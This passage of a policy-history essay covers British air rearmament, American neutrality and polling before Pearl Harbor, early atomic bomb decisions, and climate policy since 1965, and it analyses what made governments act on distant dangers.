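Baldwin then made matters worse. He promised that within a year Britain would have a margin of nearly 50 per cent over Germany in the air in Europe, but let people think he meant two years. In May 1935 he told the Commons that he had been wrong, although his forecast had been reasonable for the date he had in mind. Together, the two men shook the government's confidence in the Air Staff's intelligence, which was more accurate than either Churchill's numbers or Hitler's boasts. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), a speaker welcomed Hitler's latest speech as a contribution to a general settlement.

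## The United States, the war in Europe and the atomic bomb, 1937 to 1941

While British ministers argued about how to pay for defence against Germany, most American politicians were looking for ways to stay out of any war Germany might start. The United States had an ocean on each side, and its neighbours were no threat. Yet by the autumn of 1941, before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it had a peacetime draft, was giving Britain weapons on credit, and had begun to look seriously at building an atomic bomb. The public closely followed the decisions on the draft and aid to Britain but knew nothing about the work on the bomb.

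### The neutrality laws

By the 1930s many Americans believed that their country should have stayed out of the First World War, as the Air & Space Forces Association's *FDR Shatters the Illusion* (2007) recounts. A Senate inquiry led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated whether bankers and arms makers had drawn the country in. Congress responded with a series of Neutrality Acts. In 1935 it banned arms sales to all sides once the president declared that a war existed, and in 1936 it banned loans to them. In 1937 it barred Americans from travelling on warring countries' ships, and let the president require those countries to pay cash for goods other than arms and carry them away themselves. Each ban removed something that people blamed for American entry into the war in 1917, but treating all sides alike favoured whichever had armed first.

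In November 1935 the pollster George Gallup asked Americans nearly the same question that the Peace Ballot had put to the British, whether their country should join others to stop one nation from attacking another. Only 29 per cent said yes, according to an unofficial list of his results, *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*. In October 1937, 69 per cent trusted stricter neutrality laws more than leaving the matter to the president, and 73 per cent wanted a national vote before Congress could declare war. In January 1938 the House of Representatives came within 21 votes of taking up a constitutional amendment requiring such a vote. Americans were quite willing to arm, though, as long as they did not have to promise anything to anyone overseas. In the same month, 74 per cent wanted a larger navy and 80 per cent a larger air force.

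### The quarantine speech

Japan invaded China in July 1937. On 5 October, in Chicago, President Franklin Roosevelt compared the spread of war to an epidemic and suggested that peaceful nations should quarantine the aggressors. He did not say which countries he meant or what a quarantine would involve.

Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's Secretary of State, later remembered a "quick and violent" reaction against the quarantine idea, and several historians have written that Roosevelt backed down in response. Reports from the time are more mixed. Time's *National Affairs* found more approval in the press for the speech than for any Roosevelt step "in many a month". The opponents included the Wall Street Journal, six peace organisations and Senator Nye. Among the editorials in ALBA's *Excerpts from Roosevelt’s “Quarantine Speech” of October 5, 1937*, one is plainly hostile, while the Chattanooga Times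 editorial is mostly puzzled about whether Roosevelt meant to join in policing the world or only to encourage Britain and France to do so.

*Roosevelt and the Aftermath of the Quarantine Speech* (1962) argues that Roosevelt did not back down at once. He thought he could win the public over, and hoped that a conference on China in Brussels that November would lead to some form of pressure on Japan. He gave up only in mid-November. By then senators had come out against any such move, the French were obstructing it and the American economy was in trouble. He had also been careful about his words, telling reporters the day after the speech that "sanctions" was a terrible word to use.

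The early approval is weak evidence that Americans would have supported action, because Roosevelt had not yet said what action would demand of them. Time magazine guessed that the idea would stay popular unless it threatened to involve the country in war. Still, the usual account overstates how immediate and firm public opposition was, and a president who believes that account will test opinion less often.

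### Two questions about the same war

When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, 58 per cent of Americans wanted to sell Britain and France aircraft and other war materials, and 16 per cent wanted to send the army and navy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *American Public Opinion on Helping Allies and Trading Territory for Peace*. In November, Congress lifted the arms embargo for buyers who paid cash and used their own ships.

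Over the next two years Gallup repeatedly asked two questions that are easy to confuse. One was how people would vote on entering the war against Germany and Italy. The other was whether it was more important to stay out or "to help England win, even at the risk of getting into the war". The figures below come from the Gallup volumes on ibiblio, an online library, and from Gallup's newspaper column *Stay out of Europe's 'shooting war' but help Great Britain, voters say* (Gallup, 1941). They leave out people with no opinion.

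| When Gallup asked | Would enter the war | Would help England at the risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1940 | 7% | 36% |
| July 1940 | 14% | 39% |
| October 1940 | 17% | 50% |
| December 1940 | 15% | 60% |
| March 1941 | 17% | 67% |
| May 1941 | 21% | 61% |

The interviews for the July and October figures on entering the war began a few days earlier, in June and September. In May 1940, interviewers also put the question more bluntly than they did later, asking about declaring war on Germany and sending the army and navy abroad to fight.

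Gallup's samples were poor by modern standards. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (2011), compared one of his polls from December 1940 with the census. Women made up half the adult population but only a third of the sample, Southerners a quarter but only 12 per cent, and African Americans 9 per cent but only 3 per cent. Gallup deliberately underrepresented these groups because he wanted to predict elections and they voted less. His interviewers also chose whom to approach, and almost 30 per cent of a typical sample had been to college, compared with 11 per cent of the country.

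When Berinsky and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the census, support for the draft never changed by more than half a percentage point. Southerners favored military action more than average and women less, and the polls included too few of both, so the two errors happened to roughly cancel out. They did not cancel out on every subject. On party loyalty, reweighting raised the Democrats' share by four points. But the trends over time hardly changed, so the movements in the table are probably real, though no single figure should be treated as very precise.

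### The fall of France

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. Polls show that this changed which side Americans expected to win. Most already believed that Germany would be dangerous to them if it won. In September 1939, 58 per cent told Gallup that Germany would eventually attack the United States if the Allies lost, and in April 1940, 65 per cent of those with an opinion said so. But they did not expect the Allies to lose. In the first days of May 1940, 55 per cent thought that the Allies would win and 17 per cent that Germany would. At the end of June, the figures were 32 and 35 per cent.

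So the public already believed that a German victory would be a threat, and in six weeks it learned that one was likely. In the rule for urgency, *p* had jumped. *L* had jumped too, because warships and trained soldiers take years to produce and Britain might not hold out that long. In late May only 15 per cent thought the country's forces were strong enough to keep it safe from attack.

Roosevelt's first step, on 16 May, was to ask for about $1 billion more for defence, and 86 per cent of people approved. Around three-quarters of people, rich and poor, said they would pay a special tax for it. Larger requests followed in the summer. The federal government spent about $1.7 billion on defence in the year to June 1940 and $6.4 billion in the year after, a rise from under 2 per cent of national income to between 5 and 6 per cent. A similar increase had taken Britain about four years.

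On 19 July Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised expanding the fleet by about 70 per cent so that it could fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. The House had passed it by 316 votes to none. Most of the new ships would take years to build, so Congress was preparing for a war in the mid-1940s as much as for the one in progress.

The draft needed more of a push, which came from outside the government. Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer who had organised officer training before the First World War, began campaigning for conscription with a few friends on 8 May, two days before the German attack. He fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur well, because his proposal was already written when the policy window opened. A Republican congressman and an anti-Roosevelt Democrat introduced the bill on 20 June. Public support for a year's compulsory service rose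 from 50 per cent in mid-May to 67 per cent in July and 71 per cent in August. Roosevelt did not publicly endorse the bill until August. He signed it on 16 September, seven weeks before an election, creating the first peacetime draft in American history.

The fall of France meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and the public learned of it as soon as officials did. The harm was concentrated in a particular place, but 3,000 miles away, and the event mattered to Americans for what it revealed about their own future. It also changed their view of the First World War. Gallup found that the share who considered entering that war a mistake fell from 59 per cent in November 1939 to 39 per cent in December 1940, although no new facts about 1917 had come out in between.

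### What the defeat of France did not change

These events did little to make Americans want to fight. Time's *War & Peace* reported that the share in favour of entering the war reached 19 per cent when France fell and dropped to 15 per cent in July. In November 1941, after German submarines had killed American sailors, 26 per cent wanted Congress to declare war on Germany and 63 per cent did not.

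Votes in the House narrowed as the measures came closer to fighting.

| Measure | Date of House vote | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | June 1940 | 316 | 0 |
| Peacetime draft | September 1940 | 263 | 149 |
| Lend-Lease | February 1941 | 260 | 165 |
| Longer service for drafted men | August 1941 | 203 | 202 |
| Armed merchant ships allowed into war zones | November 1941 | 212 | 194 |

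Lend-Lease let the president supply weapons, without payment in cash, to any country whose defence he judged vital to American security. Britain was running out of dollars, and Roosevelt presented the plan as a way to help it win without sending Americans to fight. Congress soon voted $7 billion for Lend-Lease, more than the United States had spent on its own defence in the previous year.

The vote of August 1941 was on whether to keep draftees in the army beyond the one year that the draft law of 1940 had promised them. Without an extension, the army would have begun to lose them that autumn, just as they became useful. In late July, Gallup found 50 per cent in favour of keeping them longer and 45 per cent against, according to the 1941 volume on ibiblio. The South was in favour by 63 to 32, and the Great Lakes region was against by 56 to 39. Congressmen were therefore divided much as their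 voters were, and the House passed the extension by one vote. A defeat could well have led to a shorter extension, so the United States probably did not come as close to disbanding its army as people often say. Even so, half the House refused to break the promise to the draftees 14 months after the fall of France, when German armies were deep inside the Soviet Union.

The draft law also barred draftees from serving outside the Western Hemisphere, except in American possessions. The army asked Congress to lift the restriction, but in October 53 per cent of the public still opposed lifting it.

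### Did leaders lead opinion or follow it?

*Historians and the isolationists* (Rauchway, 2025) challenges the argument of some historians that Roosevelt had to deceive a reluctant public into war. It argues that how reluctant the public seems depends on which poll one reads. Large majorities would have voted to stay out, but about 65 per cent consistently thought it more important to defeat Germany, even at the risk of war, which was roughly Roosevelt's policy. In November 1941, 70 per cent said they would support going to war if their leaders and military advisers told them there was no other way to defeat Germany.

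This is a good correction, but a fair number of those who told Gallup they would risk war to help England evidently hoped that war would not come. In April 1941 Gallup asked whether people would favour going to war if the US navy escorted merchant ships and German submarines sank some of its warships. 40 per cent said yes and 50 per cent said no.

Roosevelt followed public opinion on the draft, waiting until two-thirds of the public supported it. He was also cautious about giving Britain 50 old destroyers in exchange for bases. He announced the deal in early September 1940, after Gallup had found 62 per cent in favour of selling them, but without a vote in Congress. He can fairly be described as ahead of Congress and slightly behind the polls for most of the period.

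The polls partly reflected what politicians were saying. Berinsky and colleagues point out that support for helping England rose as leaders of both parties came to agree on it. Before Pearl Harbor, Democrats who paid close attention to politics were more likely to take Roosevelt's side, while attentive Republicans were less likely to. Gallup's polls on Lend-Lease show a similar pattern. In mid-January 1941, Gallup asked whether the government should lend or lease war materials if Britain could not pay, and 62 per cent of Republicans approved. Two weeks later he asked whether Congress should pass "the President's Lend-Lease Bill", and only 38 per cent of Republicans said yes. The comparison isn't perfect, since more Republicans gave qualified answers the second time and the bill gave the president wide powers that some of them disliked for good reasons. But attaching Roosevelt's name to the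 policy did not increase Republican support.

Events therefore caused the alarm in 1940, and agreement between the parties helped turn it into law. Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president, backed the draft during the campaign, which made it much harder to use against Roosevelt. Nobody knows whether Congress would ever have declared war on Germany first, because Hitler declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor.

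### A letter about uranium

No event like the fall of France made the danger of an atomic bomb, now a common comparison in debates about AI policy, seem urgent. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was working in New York, saw that each split nucleus might release neutrons that would split others, in a chain reaction. He drafted a warning to Roosevelt with Albert Einstein, who signed it on 2 August 1939.

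Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked achievable, and that it could conceivably, though much less certainly, lead to extremely powerful bombs. He warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port. According to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, he also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that its physicists were working on the subject. He asked for little, mainly an official who would keep in touch with the physicists in America and help them find money, including from private donors.

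Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, did not deliver the letter until 11 October. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* attributes the delay to the outbreak of war, but the war began in September and so cannot explain the delay in August. The Library of Congress (2020) adds that Sachs feared Roosevelt would overlook the letter and waited until he could read it to him in person. By the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt understood that the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, and told an aide, "This requires action!"

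The government set up a committee, which met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with officers from the army and navy. According to Szilard's recollections in the UC San Diego Library, the physicists had wanted only official recognition, so that they could raise private money. The question of funds came up through "a comedy of errors", and the committee promised them $6,000 for graphite. By February 1940 the physicists had heard nothing more.

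### Two slow years

A small grant was a defensible response to a small probability of an enormous harm, because it was a cheap way to learn whether the danger was real. In the rule for urgency, *V* stands for the value of learning this while waiting. But waiting has that value only if somebody is doing the experiments, and very few people were for much of the next two years. By November 1941, the government had approved 16 uranium contracts totaling about $300,000.

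The main obstacle was that most experts doubted a bomb was possible in time. Sachs told Szilard that he had already raised uranium with Roosevelt, but that two leading physicists at Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and George Pegram, thought the prospects of a bomb remote (from the encyclopaedia entry *Einstein–Szilard letter*). Only uranium-235 splits easily, but it makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and nobody had separated more than a trace of it. Briggs was cautious and secretive, and his committee thought at least as much about power for submarines as about bombs.

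In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer with easy access to Roosevelt, took charge of a new agency for military research and put the Briggs committee under it. He was sceptical too. In May 1941, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences advised him that atomic bombs could hardly be built before 1945. The estimate, which proved correct, did little to speed up the work.

### The MAUD report

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in England, made the estimate that changed minds about the atomic bomb. They calculated that a bomb made of pure uranium-235 would need about a kilogram of it. Others had assumed that a bomb would need tonnes of ordinary uranium. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check their work. The committee reported in July 1941, and its main figures are compared here with what happened.

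| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium in one bomb | about 11 kg | about 64 kg |
| Explosive force | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons |
| Cost | £5 million (about $20 million) for a plant | about $2 billion for the American programme |
| First bomb | material ready by the end of 1943 | July 1945 |

The cost comparison is a little unfair because the Americans built several kinds of plant and also made plutonium. Still, the committee was badly wrong on nearly every figure. Its report was effective anyway because it gave officials a specific plant to argue about, with an estimated cost and date.

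MAUD's findings almost failed to reach American leaders because Briggs had locked the papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941, and he spent the next weeks pressing the case with American scientists whom Bush trusted. On 9 October, two months before Pearl Harbor, Bush took the findings to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could make a bomb and what it would cost, but to come back before building anything. Large-scale funding followed in 1942.

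Einstein's letter of 1939 brought the subject to the president's attention and led to a committee, but two years later that committee was part of the problem. The Nuclear Museum's statement that there is "no doubt" the letter was vital therefore needs some qualification. Fear of a German bomb can't explain the timing either, because the letter had already raised it. In 1941 a new, costed estimate persuaded Bush, who had direct access to Roosevelt and already controlled a research budget. Einstein was far more famous, but he had no position in the government and no plan to put to it. Fear of Germany then made the estimate urgent, because if a bomb was possible within about two years, German physicists might already be halfway there.

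### A race against a slow rival

Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Its army had started a uranium project in September 1939, but early in 1942 the army's weapons office decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed most of the work to civilian researchers. German scientists never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

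In 1941 it was reasonable to fear a German atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany held the Czech uranium mines and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. American officials would waste money if they overestimated the German program, but they might lose the war if they underestimated it. Most of their evidence was consistent with either a fast program or a slow one. A country at war may stop selling uranium, and its physicists may go quiet, whether or not it is building a bomb. Without better evidence, Allied scientists tended to assume that the Germans had already made the same discoveries.

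A government that acts urgently because of a rival's progress is therefore relying on its intelligence about that rival, and the Americans got theirs late. They organised the Alsos mission to investigate the German project only in the autumn of 1943, when they were already building enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State. In November 1944 the mission's members found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people, and the United States was also fighting Japan. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to be there. Everyone else carried on, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

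## Climate change since 1965

*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee with a foreword by President Lyndon Johnson, contained the first official American warning about carbon dioxide. Anyone could buy the report for $1.25, whereas Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about uranium in private. Nearly every country has since joined a climate treaty, yet in 2025 the world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in any earlier year.

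### The first warnings

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. DeSmog's *A U.S. President Was First Informed of CO2's Impact 59 Years Ago* (2024) identifies a memorandum to Johnson on 13 January 1965 as the earliest mention of the subject to a president. The report that November included a 23-page appendix on it. According to Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, the scientists expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by close to 25 per cent by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes their view that the changes might be "not controllable through local or even national efforts".

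The report suggested special taxes on polluters in general. For carbon dioxide, the only remedy it discussed was offsetting the warming by scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at perhaps $500 million a year. It did not propose burning less fuel. Johnson responded by promising more basic research on pollution and more scientists to do it. The danger was now acknowledged, but nobody had a remedy that a politician could have adopted. Funding for climate research rose for a few years and then stagnated, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026).

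In July 1977 Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, told him that climate change could bring catastrophic changes to harvests, markets and migration. Press recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky". *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson 2020) traces this language to the civil defence officials of the 1950s, who wanted Americans to worry about nuclear war but stay calm. In practice, Press's policy meant paying for research and leaving energy policy alone. He and his colleagues thought they had about ten years to build a scientific consensus. In terms of the rule for urgency, they assumed a high *V*, the value of what a government learns while it waits.

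### The Charney report

In July 1979, nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days at Woods Hole on Cape Cod. The White House had asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the predictions. The group narrowed this to one question, which was how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, reasoned roughly as follows:

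1. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, a figure they trusted to within 25 per cent.
2. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat. They looked for effects that might cancel this, such as extra low cloud, and found none strong enough.
3. The more realistic computer models gave between 2°C and 3.5°C of warming.
4. They allowed another 0.5°C at the bottom of that range for error, and 1°C at the top because they understood high clouds so poorly.

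This gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about 3°C the most probable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

The finding about the oceans mattered more for policy. Charney and his colleagues thought that deeper water might absorb heat fast enough to delay the warming by several decades. Temperatures would then rise little until the air already held enough carbon dioxide to make a large change inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". If he was right, Press had overestimated *V*, because the clearest evidence would arrive after the damage had become unavoidable.

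The report did not change energy policy. In the same month, Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would have produced more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. Americans were short of oil, and the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March had set back nuclear power. In April 1980 a draft report from another White House office emphasised the risks of carbon dioxide. Press complained that these were "so speculative and uncertain" that publicising them would be a disservice at a time of national trauma. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes his letter and points out that Charney's group never recommended a policy. JASON, a panel of physicists that advised the government on defence, had estimated similar warming and said that it was not the time for far-reaching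 action.

Congress held a first hearing on the greenhouse effect in April 1980, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Losing Earth Full Text Summary*, and then ordered another study.

### Two reports in one week

That study, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983, two days after a report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| | EPA | National Academy of Sciences |
| --- | --- | --- |
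| Carbon dioxide doubles | by 2060 | around 2070 |
| Warming | 2°C by mid-century, 5°C by 2100 | probably in the lower part of Charney's range for a doubling |
| Sea-level rise | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | about 70 cm in a century |
| Advice | research, and preparing to adapt | research, including on other fuels, and no change in energy policy yet |

The press presented the reports as opposites. The New York Times put the EPA's warning on its front page, and its science writer summed up the Academy's message as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration used the Academy's report to call the EPA's alarmist.

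The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that the Academy committee's chairman, William Nierenberg, had for political reasons played down his colleagues' concern. Nierenberg's son and colleagues reply that the whole committee endorsed the text, and that its report and EPA's gave much the same advice. EPA's *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* supports the second point. It tested whether limits on fossil fuels would slow the warming, and concluded that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference, reducing the warming by 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C, and that no such ban was economically or politically possible. EPA sounded more alarmed than the committee, but both told the government to do more research. They differed about how bad the warming would be and how soon it would come, and the Academy's numbers have turned out closer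 to later estimates.

Many Americans knew about the problem but didn't think about it much. In a 1981 survey, 38 per cent of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. When pollsters described it, nearly two-thirds called it at least somewhat serious. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) finds that most of these people would never have raised it themselves, and that press coverage was already falling by 1984.

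### The summer of 1988

James Hansen of NASA testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, when much of the United States was in drought and the temperature in Washington was 98°F (37°C). Hansen (1988) concluded in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already large enough to make heatwaves more likely.

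His often-quoted figure of 99 per cent applied only to the first part of this argument. Hansen calculated that warming of that size had about a 1 per cent probability of occurring by chance. His case that greenhouse gases had caused it rested on how well the pattern matched his model, and many colleagues thought he had drawn that conclusion too soon. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. Hansen was right, but a cautious scientist could reasonably have disagreed with him in 1988.

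He also said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and the report that the Associated Press (2018) republished thirty years later put this in its opening sentence. It made little difference to how people understood the event. By September, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Greenhouse Effect’* (1988) was setting the testimony beside that day's temperatures in four cities and the news of failing crops. (People still argue over whether Senator Tim Wirth chose the date because it was usually hot. The Parrot and the Igloo's *Notes* collects the conflicting accounts.)

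Within weeks, members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate carbon dioxide, Columbia Magazine reports. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to organise an international response. In September, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the Royal Society that humanity had "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself", according to The New World's *The heatwave that first hit home*. The United Nations' environment and weather agencies founded the IPCC the same year. Governments are its members and approve its summaries line by line, which makes the text cautious but also makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later.

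The central estimate of warming had hardly changed since Charney, so it can't explain why a policy window opened in 1988 but not in 1979. But the temperature record had changed. When Charney's group met, the world had if anything cooled since the middle of the century, as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) points out, and some journalists were writing about a coming ice age. By 1988 the four warmest years on record had all been in the 1980s. Energy politics had changed too. In 1979 coal was the government's answer to a national emergency, but by 1988 oil was cheap and Carter's synthetic fuel programme had ended. Governments had also just signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, so an international agreement about the atmosphere no longer seemed far-fetched.

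The drought made this politically useful five months before an election. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) argues that scientists' claims had drawn little attention until that summer's drought created a "social scare", and that people became less receptive as the scare wore off. This fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event, although the expert who benefited most from the drought had declined to say that global warming caused it.

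### A treaty without deadlines

When the opportunity to act came, there was still no remedy that was both ready and cheap. A conference of scientists and officials in Toronto in June 1988 proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but no large country adopted the target. Governments instead agreed on a framework, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

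The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is meant to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it does not define that level. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, though the George H. W. Bush administration had insisted that this target not be binding. The US Senate approved the treaty within four months of its signing. American emissions in 2000 were about a seventh higher than in 1990.

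Climate change was now on leaders' agendas, and research had money. Congress had created a permanent climate research programme in 1990. As Downs would have predicted, the institutions set up during the years of alarm remained after public concern faded. The last of the four levels of response, accepting a burden that voters or a powerful group would resent, was still missing.

### Who pays, and when

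Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit comes decades later. How much a government should spend today therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down a benefit for each year of delay. Suppose warming will do $1 trillion of damage a century from now. At the 1.4 per cent that the British economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review, preventing that damage is worth about $250 billion today. At 4.5 per cent, closer to the rates that the American economist William Nordhaus took from market returns, it is worth about $12 billion. Both men accepted the same climate science. Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later, while Nordhaus thought governments should not accept a poor return on climate policy when other investments would leave future generations better off.

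Auld, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*, add that governments don't stick to the discounting they profess. Governments promise emissions cuts for a distant year, then weaken the promise as the year approaches. Another feature that Auld and colleagues think makes climate change "super wicked" is that the people who want to solve it also cause it whenever they drive or heat a house.

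The costs of limiting emissions are also more concentrated than the benefits. A limit on coal threatens particular miners, residents of mining towns and shareholders, who know what they stand to lose and have organisations to defend it. Few people lobby for benefits such as cheaper flood defences in 2080, which would help nearly everyone, but only a little.

Countries are also tempted to free ride. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm worldwide and a country suffers 5 per cent of it, that country gains $5 by not emitting the tonne. If avoiding the emission costs $30, it is worthwhile for the world as a whole but not for the country alone. An internal Exxon study from 1979, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) later put on record, made a similar point, that American restrictions on their own would only delay the build-up of carbon dioxide for a short time.

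Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), doubt that free riding explains much about climate policy. If it did, governments would watch each other closely and cut emissions only when others did. But the European Union went ahead with its targets after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and policy within a country tends to change when a different coalition wins power there. Their view seems right for most of the record. Even if the fear of free riding doesn't determine what states do, it can still be a powerful argument in domestic politics, as it was in the American debate over Kyoto.

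### Byrd-Hagel and Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions targets, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or any that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period.

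The first condition ruled out the treaty under negotiation, because governments had agreed in 1995 that the talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. At Kyoto the American negotiators accepted a target of cutting emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels anyway. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

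The vote probably overstates the opposition, since some senators who wanted a treaty, including John Kerry, supported the resolution as a bargaining position. Its supporters also had a fair point, because China's emissions were rising fast and passed those of the United States within ten years. Developing countries replied, just as fairly, that rich countries had put most of the extra carbon dioxide in the air and still emitted far more per person. Opponents of action only needed this argument to continue.

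### Organised doubt

Fossil fuel companies had followed the science from early on. The 1979 Exxon study predicted that burning more coal would bring dramatic changes in climate within 75 years. After the Charney report, according to the Pulitzer Center's summary, companies began to worry that the public would blame them and that new rules would hurt their business. In 1989 oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits and emphasised what scientists did not know. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science.

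*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, tested how much Exxon's scientists had known by comparing the global temperature projections in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 with what happened. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average the projections implied warming of 0.2°C per decade, very close to the actual rate, and they were at least as good as those of independent scientists at the time. In an earlier study of Exxon's communications, Supran and Oreskes had found that about 80 per cent of the internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the climate, while about 80 per cent of the company's paid articles in the New York Times expressed doubt.

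The comparison is damaging because it shows that Exxon advertised more uncertainty about the basic science than its own researchers had. But its scientists took some of these projections from outside researchers and published others in journals that anyone could read, so the company was not keeping them secret. A good temperature forecast also doesn't settle how much harm the warming will do or how much it is worth paying to avoid it.

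It is harder to say how much the campaigns changed policy, since senators from coal states had reasons to vote as they did even without the advertising. The campaigns may have had a more lasting effect on the press, which often reported a dispute between two equal sides. According to the American Institute of Physics, American media did not clearly report until about 2005 that scientists had resolved the main question.

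### A party question

In the 1980s, a person's views on warming could already be guessed from their views on regulation. Voters divided by party later. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats said that the effects of warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

The evidence for warming grew stronger in those ten years, so voters were evidently responding to something else. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a single measure of concern. Statements by party leaders and the state of the economy explained most of the changes in concern. Berinsky and colleagues found that party leaders had a similar influence on polls in the early 1940s, but on climate the leaders increasingly disagreed with each other.

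The division has made American policy easy to reverse. A bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. The law relied on subsidies and avoided a general tax on carbon. Politicians elsewhere have also become wary of such taxes. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 after two years, France abandoned a fuel tax increase in 2018 because of protests, and Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers in 2025.

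### The case for going slowly

Some people who wanted slower action fully accepted the science. Nordhaus recommended a "ramp", with modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* that the world could reach the same final concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by starting slowly. Power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out costs much less than scrapping them early. Technology would improve in the meantime, and later generations would probably be richer.

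Development is a separate argument, and for many governments the strongest. China and India used coal to bring electricity and factory jobs to hundreds of millions of people. Poverty also makes people more vulnerable to heat and floods, so growth protects them even as it adds to the warming.

Economists disagree so much about the damage from warming that they can't tell a finance minister what the right price of carbon is. Nordhaus's models imply that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by a few per cent. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a loss of 12 per cent for each additional degree. Another 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, predicted a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century. The journal retracted it in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the result.

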